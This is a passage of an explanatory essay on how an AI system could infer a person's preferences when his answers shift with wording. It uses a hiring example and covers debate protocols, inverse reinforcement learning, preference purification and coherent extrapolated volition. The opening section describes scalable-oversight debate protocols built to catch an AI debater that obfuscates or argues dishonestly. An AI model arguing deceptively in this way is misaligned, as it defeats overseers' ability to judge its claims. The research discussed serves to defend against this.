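Theorists have since made debate more robust to uncertainty in the parts of an argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses a trick in which the defender splits an easy question into hard ones. For example, the defender could argue that a huge number is prime by dividing the smaller numbers into ranges and claiming that no range contains a factor. A quick test shows both debaters that a factor exists, but neither can find it. In the new protocol, the critic gives a probability for each part of the argument instead of locating the flaw. The defender gains only by identifying a probability that is too high or too low.

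An honest defender can be sure of winning only if its argument is *ρ-stable*. This means that if every part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong, however the errors are related. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug say that it works. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong, so ρ = 4. If each study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 20% chance, even if the errors always occur together. (An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and a revision of July 2026 corrects it.)

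This improves on simple voting, which requires independent errors. But each part must still have a small chance of error, and if a change of wording usually reverses Martin's answer, his chance of error is large under one of the two wordings. UK AISI's agenda notes that theorists may be unable to prove that their protocols are stable, and calls for experiments with real people to test how small changes to the inputs affect the protocols.

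The guarantee against a dishonest defender holds only on average over questions from a distribution μ. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol that works for each question separately. The defender again splits its claim into parts. If the critic shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors in those parts, the defender loses. Otherwise, the critic picks one part for the next round.

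Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and the defender lists k papers as supporting it. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least k − 49 of those listed don't. A critic who picks a listed paper at random therefore has at least a (k − 49)/k chance of finding one that doesn't support the claim. This minimum is about one in four if the defender lists 66 papers, but one in 50 if the defender lists 50, and the critic might then have to check them all. The protocol excludes arguments like this, and Li and colleagues think people should be suspicious of them anyway when each part depends on a fuzzy human judgment.

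The test for sensitivity applies within one set of answers. If Martin would answer 66 of 99 questions in Eve's favour under one wording and 33 of 99 under another, there is a comfortable majority for her under the first wording and against her under the second, and both results would pass the test.

Chen and colleagues use a single AI system instead of two debaters. The system has to prove its result to a person who spot-checks a few of the human judgments behind it. The method works if changing a small fraction of those judgments would leave the result unchanged. They measure this fraction over the judgments that the task itself uses, which avoids the mismatch between a debate's questions and ordinary ones. But a wording that appears throughout the task could shift far more than a small fraction of them.

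Other theorists have tried to reduce how much the judge has to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a problem can be written as a circuit of about a million simple logical operations, the judge needs to inspect only about 23 bits of the debate. One debater writes out every step, the other points to an alleged mistake, and the judge checks that step. The model assumes that the judge never gets the check wrong. If the judge's reading of the step depended on how the debater described it, the verdict would also depend on that description.

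*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) drops that assumption. Its guarantees depend on two rates for each round: how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person does the check incorrectly. Anyone using the method has to supply both rates, so they face Wei Dai's question about ε again.

### What "wrong" means when the question is about values

An error rate makes sense only if there are correct answers. UK AISI's agenda explicitly assumes that what an AI system produces has some "in-theory knowable ground truth quality" even when nobody can see it immediately. This is plausible for computer code, which either does its job or doesn't, and for many predictions. It is less clear that there is a correct answer to whether a two-year gap should count against Eve. If Martin has no settled opinion on questions like this, and nothing else makes one answer correct, then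 the share of them he gets wrong is undefined, and so is any bound on it.

The formal models of debate mostly avoid this problem by treating the oracle's answer as the truth. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, human judgment is a fixed function that returns yes or no, and a debate succeeds if it reaches the conclusion that follows from those replies. Martin's answers therefore can't be wrong. But asking Martin whether to interview Eve and asking him whether to turn her down give two different functions. A debate could meet every condition of the theorem with either function, yet recommend interviewing her under one and rejecting her under the other.

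## Third view: correct the answers for error

On a third view, Martin has a real preference about Eve, and the way the colleague asks can lead him to misreport it. He can therefore be wrong, which is impossible in the formal models of debate. If researchers knew how each context distorts his answers, they could correct for it, as a navigator corrects for a compass that always points a few degrees too far east.

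Suppose again that Martin favours an interview with probability 0.3 when the colleague asks whether to interview Eve, and 0.8 when the colleague asks whether to turn her down. Let r be the probability he would give without any distortion. If the question about interviewing lowers it by a, and the question about turning her down raises it by b, then

r − a = 0.3 and r + b = 0.8

Subtracting one equation from the other gives a + b = 0.5. His answers therefore show the total of the two distortions but not the size of each. If the question about interviewing causes all the distortion, r is 0.8 and Eve should get her interview, but if the question about turning her down causes it all, r is 0.3 and she shouldn't. To find r, the designer needs a further assumption about Martin, and disagreements about this view are mostly about what could justify such an assumption.

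### Building mistakes into the model

In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an algorithm takes a record of what someone did and infers a reward function that would explain it. The reward function gives every outcome a score. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), researchers fitted a model of travellers' route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips. Economists independently developed a similar method and have used it to predict what would happen if Denmark cut its tax on new cars.

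The usual version assumes that people pick the best option apart from random slips. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) point out in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* that this assumption gives wrong conclusions about what people want when their mistakes are systematic. Someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit will look like someone who wants to smoke, however long the record of their behaviour is.

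Their remedy is to include the mistakes in the model, so that the modelled people can have false beliefs and can discount the future in a way that makes them change their minds. A reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow counts as $55 today, so the person takes $100 now instead. But $100 in 30 days counts as about $3.23 and $110 in 31 days as about $3.44, so the same person plans to wait for the larger sum. When the thirtieth day comes, they take the $100.

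Evans and his co-authors illustrate this with people walking to lunch on a simple map. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop and goes in. Beth foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid it. The algorithm calculates how probable many combinations of preferences, beliefs and impatience are, given the walks. In one test, a person chose donuts twice and the cafe once. A model that allowed only for random slips implied a preference for donuts, while the model that allowed for temptation gave a 59% chance that the person preferred the cafe.

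The researchers also asked 120 people to explain walks like Alice's and Beth's, after showing them evidence that the walker liked the cafe. Explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it got the highest ratings, so the algorithm's explanations roughly match people's in simple cases. But both assume that Alice's plan shows what she wants and her detour is a lapse. Someone who thought people only find out what they want when they smell the donuts would take the detour as showing what Alice wants and the plan as the mistake.

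### What a default reveals

Economists who study what makes people better off have the same problem when choices depend on irrelevant details. One common response, *preference purification*, is to work out what a person would have chosen without the mistakes. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how much of this can be done without a detailed model of anyone's mind.

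Suppose an employer offers two pension plans, A and B, and decides at random which one each new employee gets by default. When A is the default, 70% end up with A. When B is the default, 50% do. If defaults only ever attract people, so that nobody chooses A just because B is the default, then:

- 50% choose A regardless, since they choose it even when they have to opt out of B
- 30% choose B regardless, since they choose it even when they have to opt out of A
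- the remaining 20% take whichever plan is the default

Of the 80% who choose consistently, 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3) = 62.5% prefer A. Each employee chooses only once, so nobody can tell which individuals are consistent, but the calculation doesn't require knowing that. Averaging the results under the two defaults gives 60% instead, because it splits the 20% who follow the default equally between the two plans.

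The result depends on several assumptions. The default must not change which plan people want, as it might if they took it as advice from their employer. The employees who get each default must be alike, which random assignment ensures. Anyone who chooses the same plan under both defaults must really prefer it. This last assumption would fail if, for example, some employees always chose the plan with lower contributions because they gave too little thought to old age, since the method cannot distinguish a mistake people make in every context from a preference.

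The remaining assumption is that defaults only attract. Suppose instead that a fraction d of employees are contrary and always reject the default. Then 0.5 − d choose A regardless and 0.3 − d choose B regardless, so the share of consistent people who prefer A is

(0.5 − d) / (0.8 − 2d)

This is 62.5% when d is zero and rises to 100% when d reaches 0.3, its largest possible value, so 62.5% is still a safe minimum for the consistent group. The share of the whole workforce who prefer A, though, could then be anything from 20% to 100%.

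### The people who follow the default

Even if defaults only attract people, the calculation doesn't show what the other 20% want. The share of all employees who prefer A could be anywhere from 50%, if none of that 20% prefer it, to 70%, if all of them do. To get a single figure, we have to assume how the preferences of people who follow defaults compare with those of people who don't. If both groups are equally likely to prefer A, the figure is 62.5%. But people may follow a default because they care little about the choice or find it confusing, and people like that could also be more likely to want a different plan from those who ignore the default.

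Goldin and Reck suggest finding something that makes the default easier to resist without changing what people want. Suppose a simpler form changes the share who choose A to 62% when A is the default and 52% when B is. Now 52% choose A whichever option is the default, and 38% choose B. The simpler form has raised the share who consistently choose A by 2 points and the share who consistently choose B by 8. Only a fifth of these newly consistent people prefer A, so it would have been a mistake to assume they resembled those who were already consistent. The remaining 10% still follow the default, and nobody knows what they want.

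Goldin and Reck applied their method to a large American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically in 1998. Before the change 49.1% of them joined, and afterwards 85.9% did. The same calculation implies that 63.2% chose consistently, and that 77.7% of those wanted to join. The estimates for the others vary with the assumption:

| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Share of them who want to join | Share of all employees who want to join |
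|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49–86% |
| They want to join as often as consistent employees do | 78% | 78% |
| They want to join as often as consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 71% | 75% |
| People resist the default only when they have enough to gain | 56% | 69% |

Every specific assumption in the table implies that most employees want to join, so an employer setting one default for everyone may not need to choose between the assumptions. The assumption matters more to someone deciding about one person. We can treat applicants as Goldin and Reck treat employees, and suppose that Martin wants to interview 62.5% of the applicants about whom he makes the same decision under both wordings. Eve is outside that group because his decision about her depends on the wording. Even a perfect estimate of how many applicants outside the group he wants to interview wouldn't show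 whether he wants to interview her.

### Opposite preferences behind the same behaviour

A designer can't tell from Martin's behaviour alone which of his answers are mistakes, however much data they collect. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, and argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't help either.

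They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. All the person's good sense and all their biases belong to p. If π is a complete description of what the person would do in every situation, then an explanation of π is any pair with

p(R) = π

To make the problem as easy as possible, they suppose that an AI system already knows π perfectly. Further observation then adds nothing, because the system can already predict what it would observe.

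A person's behaviour does not rule out any reward function. Any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores its input and always produces the person's policy π, and the pair explains everything the person does.

That planner sounds like a cheat, but sensible explanations have rivals too. For any planner p, define an opposite planner −p, which does with each reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

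(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

A fairly rational person who wants R would behave identically to someone who wants the exact opposite and is as good at defeating their own aims as the first person is at achieving theirs.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Adding a few instructions to reverse the signs turns a program for (p, R) into a program for (−p, −R), so the two explanations are about equally simple.

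Some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. Since π follows from any correct pair, no pair can be much simpler than π itself. But someone who has π can construct a person who wants nothing and follows π by rote, or one whose only desire is to do exactly what π prescribes, with very little extra code. (A perverse choice of programming language could reverse these comparisons, so the results apply only to languages in which such operations are short.)

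Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the explanation we would recognise as correct is more complex than these. It would have to specify, for instance, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. They argue for this informally but don't prove it, and the problem of reversed signs doesn't depend on the conjecture.

Here are five explanations of why Martin says no when the colleague asks whether to interview Eve and no when the colleague asks whether to turn her down:

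| What Martin wants | How he gets from there to his answers |
|---|---|
| Eve to have an interview | Sensibly, except that the question about interviewing puts him off |
| Eve not to have an interview | Sensibly, except that the question about turning her down puts him off |
| To give exactly these two answers | Perfectly |
| To avoid giving exactly these two answers | By always doing what he least wants |
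| Nothing | By following a fixed rule |

If the designer asks Martin which answer he meant, his reply is one more piece of behaviour that each explanation can account for. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgments of their own rationality also vary with the framing of the issue.

They conclude that an AI system needs *normative assumptions* about what people want or how they go wrong, which it can't derive from observation. People must share some of these already, since they often agree about when someone else is making a mistake. Nobody who knows Martin would take the last three rows seriously, and a designer can reasonably exclude them. The first two are harder to choose between, because sensible people could believe either.

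### Is the choice or the price the mistake?

Preference reversals pose the same problem without any absurd explanations. The student in Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript chose the safer bet, although his final prices were 400 points for that bet and 550 for the riskier one. If he had one preference throughout, either his choice or his prices did not reflect it.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting too little, which suggests correcting the price. But his answers also fit a model in which the near-certain bet is really worth 400 points to him and the other bet 550, and near-certainty adds more than 150 points to a bet's appeal when he has to choose. That model suggests correcting the choice. Lichtenstein and Slovic did find that people set higher prices on bets with larger prizes, but people who really liked large prizes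 would do the same.

A standard from outside his answers would help. The two bets were worth almost the same on average, so if he only wanted as many points as possible in the long run, 550 was far too much and either choice was fine. But that conclusion assumes he had that goal, which we can't establish from his answers alone.

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses a similar case. Students who had just received a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to give it up, while students who could choose between a mug and money typically valued the mug at $3.12. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money. The difference seems irrational, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

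### The rational agent inside

Infante and his co-authors think the question may have no answer. They argue that preference purification depends on the picture Sugden rejects, in which a rational agent sits inside a psychological shell. Psychologists can explain how the shell interferes with decisions, but nobody has explained how the inner agent would reach its conclusions. Some economists identify the inner agent with slow, deliberate thinking. But deliberate thinking probably evolved later than fast, automatic thinking, as a support for it, and there is little reason to expect deliberate thinking alone to supply a complete set of preferences.

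Infante and colleagues imagine a man called Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is nearer the front of a cafeteria counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited intelligence, memory, information and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If none of this settles whether health or enjoyment matters more, he can still feel drawn to whatever is in front of him, and they see no principle of reasoning that he would break by taking it. Joe's choice would then depend on how the counter was arranged even if his reasoning had no flaws.

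They also criticise a method by the economists Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker for doctors who must decide for an unconscious patient. The doctor has the patient's inconsistent answers to earlier questions about risky treatments. The method uses a version of prospect theory to estimate how much the patient over- or underweighted probabilities and losses, then replaces those weights with the ones that standard theory requires.

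Infante and colleagues test the idea on a well-known puzzle about money. Many people prefer $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. If u is the value of a prize and winning nothing has value zero, their first preference requires

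0.11 × u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2.5 million)

and their second requires the reverse. The method treats such people as if they had misjudged the probabilities. But the question states the probabilities, and anyone who had just read that a chance was 1% would repeat it correctly. The people behave as if they had a false belief, and there is no sign that they do.

Infante and colleagues don't object if the doctor makes the answers consistent just to have something to work with. They call this *regularisation* and compare it to a model of unemployment that gives every job seeker one home address, although some have two and others none. A designer could regularise Martin's answers in the same way. The resulting decision about Eve would be partly the designer's own, so it would be misleading to present it as what Martin really wanted.

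### Which assumptions might be enough

This is a serious objection to correcting every inconsistency, but some inconsistencies are plainly errors by the person's own lights. Infante and colleagues accept that customers who pay more than they need to for identical electricity, because the tariffs are confusing, are making a mistake. The people who picked the worse pair of gambles in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment had made one too. In both cases we can safely assume that the person would rather have more money. There is no equally safe assumption about how much a career gap should count. (Whether people disown their inconsistent answers once they notice them is partly a matter for experiment.)

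The objection is also weaker against a defender who doesn't claim that there is an agent inside the person. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by appealing to *structural rationality*, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how they were produced. An accountant can correct books that don't balance without believing that a perfect set exists in the client's head. But the accountant needs receipts to find out which entry is wrong, and consistency alone doesn't show which of a person's attitudes to correct.

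Fairly modest assumptions might be enough to correct the answers. Suppose the designer trusts Martin's answers when he has plenty of time and sees both wordings side by side, and collects such answers for a sample of applicants. If the question about interviewing lowers his probability of favouring an interview by 0.3 for this sample, the designer can put a = 0.3 into the equations for Eve. This gives r = 0.6, so she gets an interview. Trusting those answers also rules out the theory that Martin always defeats his own aims, because he achieves them in the trusted context.

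Unlike the first view, this one doesn't require good conditions for every question, but it does require the wording to affect Martin's answer about Eve as much as his answers about the others. If *a* were only 0.1 for applicants with unusual careers, *r* would be 0.4 and Eve would lose the interview. The designer also has to justify trusting the chosen context, and could decline to rank options where there is no justification.

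Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of assumptions, combined with enough data, will be enough to infer what people want. They mention an early method that starts by treating people as nearly rational and then adjusts to fit the systematic mistakes it finds. Later work has focused on how much each assumption leaves uncertain about people's preferences. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that every algorithm of this kind must assume some relationship between what people want and what they do, and that the standard assumptions imply behaviour that differs observably from human behaviour.

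*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) works out which reward functions remain possible when people discount the future in ways like Alice's. The discounting we assume affects what we can infer from a choice. Suppose someone takes a reward worth x today instead of one worth y tomorrow. If tomorrow's rewards count for 90% of their value, y can be at most about 1.1 times x. If they count for 50%, as in the earlier example with k = 1, y can be up to twice x, so we learn less from the same choice about what an impatient person wants.

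Economists have compared their own methods in a similar way. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* distinguishes approaches that assume a person's true preferences don't depend on context from those that assume consumers are the authority on what they want. A designer who assumes that Martin's true preference is the same in every context has to explain how to find it. Relying on Martin's authority instead means explaining what to do when he gives two answers.

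How much of this a designer must settle depends on what the AI system is for. If a hiring assistant only has to predict Martin's answers, it can use any explanation in the table about Eve, because all five predict the same answers. But if it decides for itself whether she gets an interview, nobody asks Martin either question, and the explanations lead to different decisions.

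## Fourth view: act only on answers that hold under every framing

Martin says no when the colleague asks whether to interview Eve, and no again when the colleague asks whether to turn her down. His behaviour doesn't show which answer is the mistake, but on a fourth view the designer doesn't need to know. The AI system should act on Martin's judgment only where it stays the same however the colleague asks. It can interview applicants he favours under both wordings and turn down those he rejects under both, but it should treat Eve's case as undecided.

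### A ranking that no choice contradicts

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, wanted to judge what is better for people without guessing at the preferences behind their choices. They describe a choice by a pair (X, d). X is the set of available options, and d is the *ancillary condition*, which is their name for the elicitation context. C(X, d) contains whatever the person is willing to choose in that situation, and G is the list of situations that the analyst accepts as a guide. Then

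x P* y if y ∉ C(X, d) for every (X, d) in G where x and y are both available

x is *unambiguously chosen* over y if the person never chooses y when x is available. The person doesn't have to choose x every time, because a third option may be better still.

This relation can't form a cycle. If a beat b, b beat c and c beat a, then someone offered all three couldn't choose any of them, yet people always choose something (taking nothing would count as another option). Bernheim and Rangel also prove that, for every choice on the analyst's list, P* never ranks another available option above the one chosen, and that no other relation with this property ranks more pairs.

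Salant and Rubinstein (2008) independently developed a similar model in *(A, f)*. Here, *A* is a set of options and *f* is a *frame*, meaning observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but still affects the choice. Their examples of frames include the order of candidates on a ballot and a casino table on the cover of a holiday catalogue. They rank x above y if the person picks x in every frame when x and y are the only options.

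Salant and Rubinstein's relation compares options only in pairs, so it can form a cycle. Someone might pick a over b, b over c and c over a, but pick a when all three are available. The pairwise relation then has no best option. Bernheim and Rangel's relation ranks a above b and b above c, but leaves a and c unranked because the person has chosen each while the other was available.

A designer who applies either relation to real people has to allow for random variation in their answers. If Martin favours an applicant in every context but slips one time in ten, the chance that 20 answers include no slip is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A rule that required every answer to agree would therefore discard most of his views. It is more sensible to take his usual answer in each context and then check whether those answers agree.

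### Three framings of one application

Suppose the firm can interview Eve, phone her about the gap first, or turn her down, and that Martin ranks these options differently in three framings:

| Framing | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| He has just read her work samples | Interview | Phone | Turn down |
| He has just read her résumé | Phone | Interview | Turn down |
| He has two minutes to answer | Turn down | Interview | Phone |

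If the list contains only the first two framings, interviewing Eve and phoning her both beat turning her down, and neither beats the other. The system can rule out turning her down, but it can't choose between interviewing and phoning. Under the two-minute framing, Martin is in a hurry and would rather turn Eve down than do either, and he would rather add her to the interview list than find time to phone her. With this framing added, each option ranks above each of the others in at least one framing, so no ranking of any two options holds under all three.

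Adding framings can remove rankings but can't reverse them, whereas under averaging, adding one can reverse the result. Eve's recruiter could add a framing to stop the system from turning her down, but adding one couldn't make it prefer to interview her. Removing framings gives someone much more control. A designer could make the system turn Eve down by keeping only the two-minute framing, or interview her by keeping only the work-sample framing.

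### Deciding which framings count

Bernheim and Rangel suggest separating content from context by asking what would change if somebody else made the decision. Eve's two-year gap is the same whether Martin or an AI system decides, so it is part of the option's content. The colleague's wording and Martin's hurry concern only how he decides, so they are context.

Under this test, the name on a résumé also counts as content, because it stays the same whoever decides. If Martin ranks applicants with African American names lower under every wording, his prejudice counts as a stable judgment, and the system acts on it. Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to separate content from context on other grounds, but a designer who treats the name as context can't justify that from Martin's choices alone.

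The designer also has to decide which contexts to leave off the list. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude those in which people misunderstand their options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know traffic comes from the right. Because these visitors don't see the oncoming cars, their decision to step out is poor evidence of what they want.

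Some exclusions of this kind are hard to avoid. Someone who made Tversky and Kahneman's two money decisions separately, and then again with the totals added up, would probably choose the worse combination the first time and the better one the second. P* would then leave the two combinations unranked, although one pays $10 more at the same odds. Excluding the separate decisions restores the ranking. The reason for excluding them is that someone who hasn't worked out the totals doesn't know what they are choosing between.

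This claim about error is narrower than the third view's, because it concerns only whether the person understands the options. When someone understands the options and still gives conflicting answers, Bernheim and Rangel are willing to keep both. They discuss a person who prefers one thing in advance and another when the moment comes, as Alice does with the cafe and the donuts. We can't tell from her choices alone whether her plan or her later choice is the better guide, so the cafe and the donuts stay unranked.

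Asking Martin which framing he trusts starts the same regress as asking him which conditions are good. For Bernheim and Rangel, his reply is one more choice in one more context, and adding it to the list can't create a ranking unless the designer also uses it to discard some of his other answers. They also doubt that analysts can simply count the framings on each side, since anyone can invent variations of a framing they like, and people may think best in a rare framing.

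In one of Salant and Rubinstein's examples, a consumer gives each option a weight and chooses the option whose weight multiplied by its number of advertisements is highest. If one option has weight 3 and another weight 1, four advertisements for the second outweigh one for the first. If the analyst allows any number of advertisements, every option wins in some frame and nothing is ranked. If each option can have between one and five, an option is ranked above another only when its weight is more than five times as large. The analyst's limit on the list of frames therefore changes the ranking even though the consumer's weights stay the same.

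### Where extrapolated wishes agree

Before economists developed these models, Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed something similar for a superintelligent AI acting on behalf of all humankind. Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his *volition*. The AI would work out what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agree and leave options open where they don't. The proposal doesn't assume that people's wishes are coherent throughout, since "coherent" refers only to the part on which the AI may act.

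Yudkowsky uses three terms for what can go wrong:

- *Spread* is unpredictability. Someone may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that the AI can't work out.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. Someone might not want a banana if they got one, and complain if they didn't.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now.

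In these terms, a 30% chance that Martin says yes to a question is an example of spread, while his refusal both to interview Eve and to turn her down looks like muddle.

One dissenting context is enough to defeat P*, but coherence comes in degrees. Yudkowsky says that a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might give way to a strong, clear one held by 10%. He also requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. He thinks this may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but probably does justify stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. If there is too much spread and muddle to proceed, the AI leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down in a controlled way.

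LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists as one of the proposal's main problems that human values may not converge. If they don't, an AI that acts only on agreement should become useless before it becomes dangerous.

The programmers still choose how the extrapolation starts, and Yudkowsky accepts that this may have a huge effect. He objects to programmers trying one method after another until the result suits them, which he calls gerrymandering. He would allow them about three tries, which gives them log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of influence over the future. Whoever lists the framings for Martin could do the same, and could guard against it by writing down the reasons for each framing before seeing which applicants it favours.

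### What to do with unranked options

When two options are unranked, the system still has to decide what to do. For questions on which people disagree, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* proposes taking an action that is reasonable either way or letting people deliberate further, with doing nothing as the fallback.

A system can sometimes find a reasonable action even when it can't rank the options. Suppose one framing leads Martin to rank interviewing Eve first, phoning her second and turning her down last, while another leads him to reverse the order. Every pair changes order, so P* leaves all three options unranked. But if he finds the phone call acceptable in both framings, the system can phone her. To learn this, the designer has to ask Martin what he finds acceptable, and that question can also be framed in different ways. His answer could depend on whether the designer asks about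 allowing something or forbidding it, as with the speeches against democracy in the 1941 survey.

Further deliberation helps if Martin lacked time or information. If he had both, the colleague will be repeating the question and will again have to choose how to word it.

The system also cannot treat unranked options as equally good. Suppose Martin prefers phoning Eve today to phoning her next week in every framing, but ranks an interview above both calls in one framing and below both in another. A system that swaps freely between unranked options could give up today's call for the interview, then the interview for next week's call, which is worse than today's call under every framing. To prevent this, it has to keep track of the options it has given up and reject any option that is worse than one of them under every framing.

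Doing nothing may seem to avoid these difficulties. Irving and Askell think inaction is usually available as a fallback for long-term safety. It may not be the best response, they write, but it is "hopefully safe", and it matches what would happen if nobody had a powerful AI system. They acknowledge that inaction is not always an option, since a driver whose brakes fail has to swerve left or right at once.

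Doing nothing still affects Eve. If the vacancy closes on Friday, leaving her application alone amounts to turning her down, but if the firm interviews everyone unless somebody objects, it gets her an interview. Inaction can also be described in different ways. Martin might agree to "keep her file open" but refuse to "let her application lapse", even if both mean that nobody touches it before Friday.

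Bernheim and Rangel describe a case, loosely based on an experiment, in which taking nothing is one of the unranked options. A shopper who could leave empty-handed takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but leaves empty-handed when there are thirty flavours. He has chosen each option over the other, so his choices don't show that taking nothing is the safe answer.

A model of defaults from Salant and Rubinstein raises a more serious problem. In the model, a person gives each option x a value u(x), and an option gets a bonus β(x) when it is the default. Let interviewing Eve be worth 6 to Martin, turning her down 5, and the bonus 2. If turning her down is the default, he does that, because 5 + 2 is more than 6. If interviewing her is the default, he interviews her, because 6 + 2 is more than 5. The two options are therefore unranked. For x to beat y under both defaults,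 we need

u(x) > u(y) + β(y)

which is also the condition for Martin to abandon y when y is the default. It follows that a system that acts on unanimous rankings, and otherwise leaves the default in place, will make exactly the decisions that Martin makes with his bias towards the default. The designer wanted to remove an effect of context and has built it into the system.

Yudkowsky saw a related problem two days after writing his essay. If changing the programmers' first solution requires very wide agreement, that solution will tend to stay in place even when people could do better. So he moved his rules about coherence out of the AI's required starting design and into a list of features that people might later choose for their world.

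Inaction is easier to defend when it keeps options open. If the vacancy has no closing date, the firm can still interview Eve next month, whereas it can't undo a call to her former employer. That is a reason to wait whatever Martin eventually says. But the comparison with a world without AI becomes a weaker defence of inaction as people come to rely on the system. Once nobody else at the firm reads applications, an assistant that does nothing about Eve leaves her worse off than if the firm had never bought it.

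### How much a partial ranking is worth

A ranking that holds under every framing gives the least guidance in the cases where a designer most wants it. Martin hardly needs help with applicants he would favour however the question was put, and the firm bought the assistant partly to help with cases like Eve's. Bernheim and Rangel concede that if the list included every conceivable situation, inconsistencies might make choice "essentially useless as a normative guide". The economist Michael Mandler called a similar difficulty a "policy paralysis problem" in the title of a 2006 paper on status quo bias.

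*Behavioral Welfare Economics* is more optimistic. It argues that useful theories of behaviour find a good deal of coherence in people's choices, so a criterion based on that coherence can still guide a wide range of judgments. Ariely and colleagues' experiment with unpleasant noise illustrates this. Suppose a person wants at least 40 cents to hear a minute of the noise after a question about a small sum, and at least 60 cents after a question about a large one. A payment of 70 cents is worth it under both framings, 30 cents isn't under either, and only payments between 40 and 60 cents are unranked. Bernheim and Rangel prove that as such effects shrink, P* approaches the ordinary ranking of someone unaffected by context.

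Framing effects on moral judgments, at the average size McDonald and colleagues estimate, would also be too small to change which option people prefer on most questions where they strongly favour one. But a designer can't tell in advance how many close questions an AI system will face.

Even a sparse ranking can exclude the worst outcomes. If Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem included a programme that saves 100 people for certain, it would lose to the programme that saves 200, whether the results were described as lives saved or as deaths (500 against 400). People who reverse their preference between the two original programmes can still rank this one consistently. Yudkowsky similarly imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI or paperclips, and points out that Fred still wouldn't want an AI to fill the solar system with paperclips. If the greatest danger from a powerful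 AI system is an outcome that nobody would choose under any description, then a target that excludes it is valuable even if it never settles whether to interview Eve.

But P* excludes an outcome only if no framing on the list leads the person to choose it. A single manipulative framing, such as ARC's advertisement that makes a man love paperclips, is enough to keep a terrible option available. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude manipulative situations, but someone would again have to recognise them.

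A designer can instead forbid any action that Martin rejects in at least one framing. A manipulator would then have to persuade him in every framing to get a bad action approved. But a single framing that makes an action look bad can block it, even if the action is as harmless as a phone call to Eve. This rule is probably too strict for everyday hiring, where the firm can correct most mistakes and delay also hurts applicants. It makes more sense for actions that nobody could undo.

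## Fifth view: no ideal conditions are privileged

According to a fifth view, Martin's answers about Eve could still vary with the wording even if he knew everything relevant and had unlimited time. The philosophers who developed this view were mostly arguing about what is good for a person, and they concluded that an idealised person's response still depends on how someone carries out the idealisation. If they are right, a designer who picks one set of ideal conditions is making a choice that facts about Martin don't determine.

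### One set of facts, many descriptions

The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed to define "good" as what it is rational to desire, meaning what a person would desire after what he called *cognitive psychotherapy*. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) describes this as a process in which the person takes the science of her day, other facts that rest on public evidence, and the principles of logic, then vividly and repeatedly pictures every fact that could affect her desires. Brandt considered this reflection "value-free" because nobody tells her what to want.

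Velleman objected that people can represent the same facts in many ways, and that how they represent them affects what they want. Suppose Eve spent her two-year gap looking after her dying father. Martin could picture this as 24 empty months on a calendar or as Eve sitting beside a hospital bed, and both pictures would be accurate. His desire depends on both the facts and how he represents them, but making him "fully informed" fixes only the facts.

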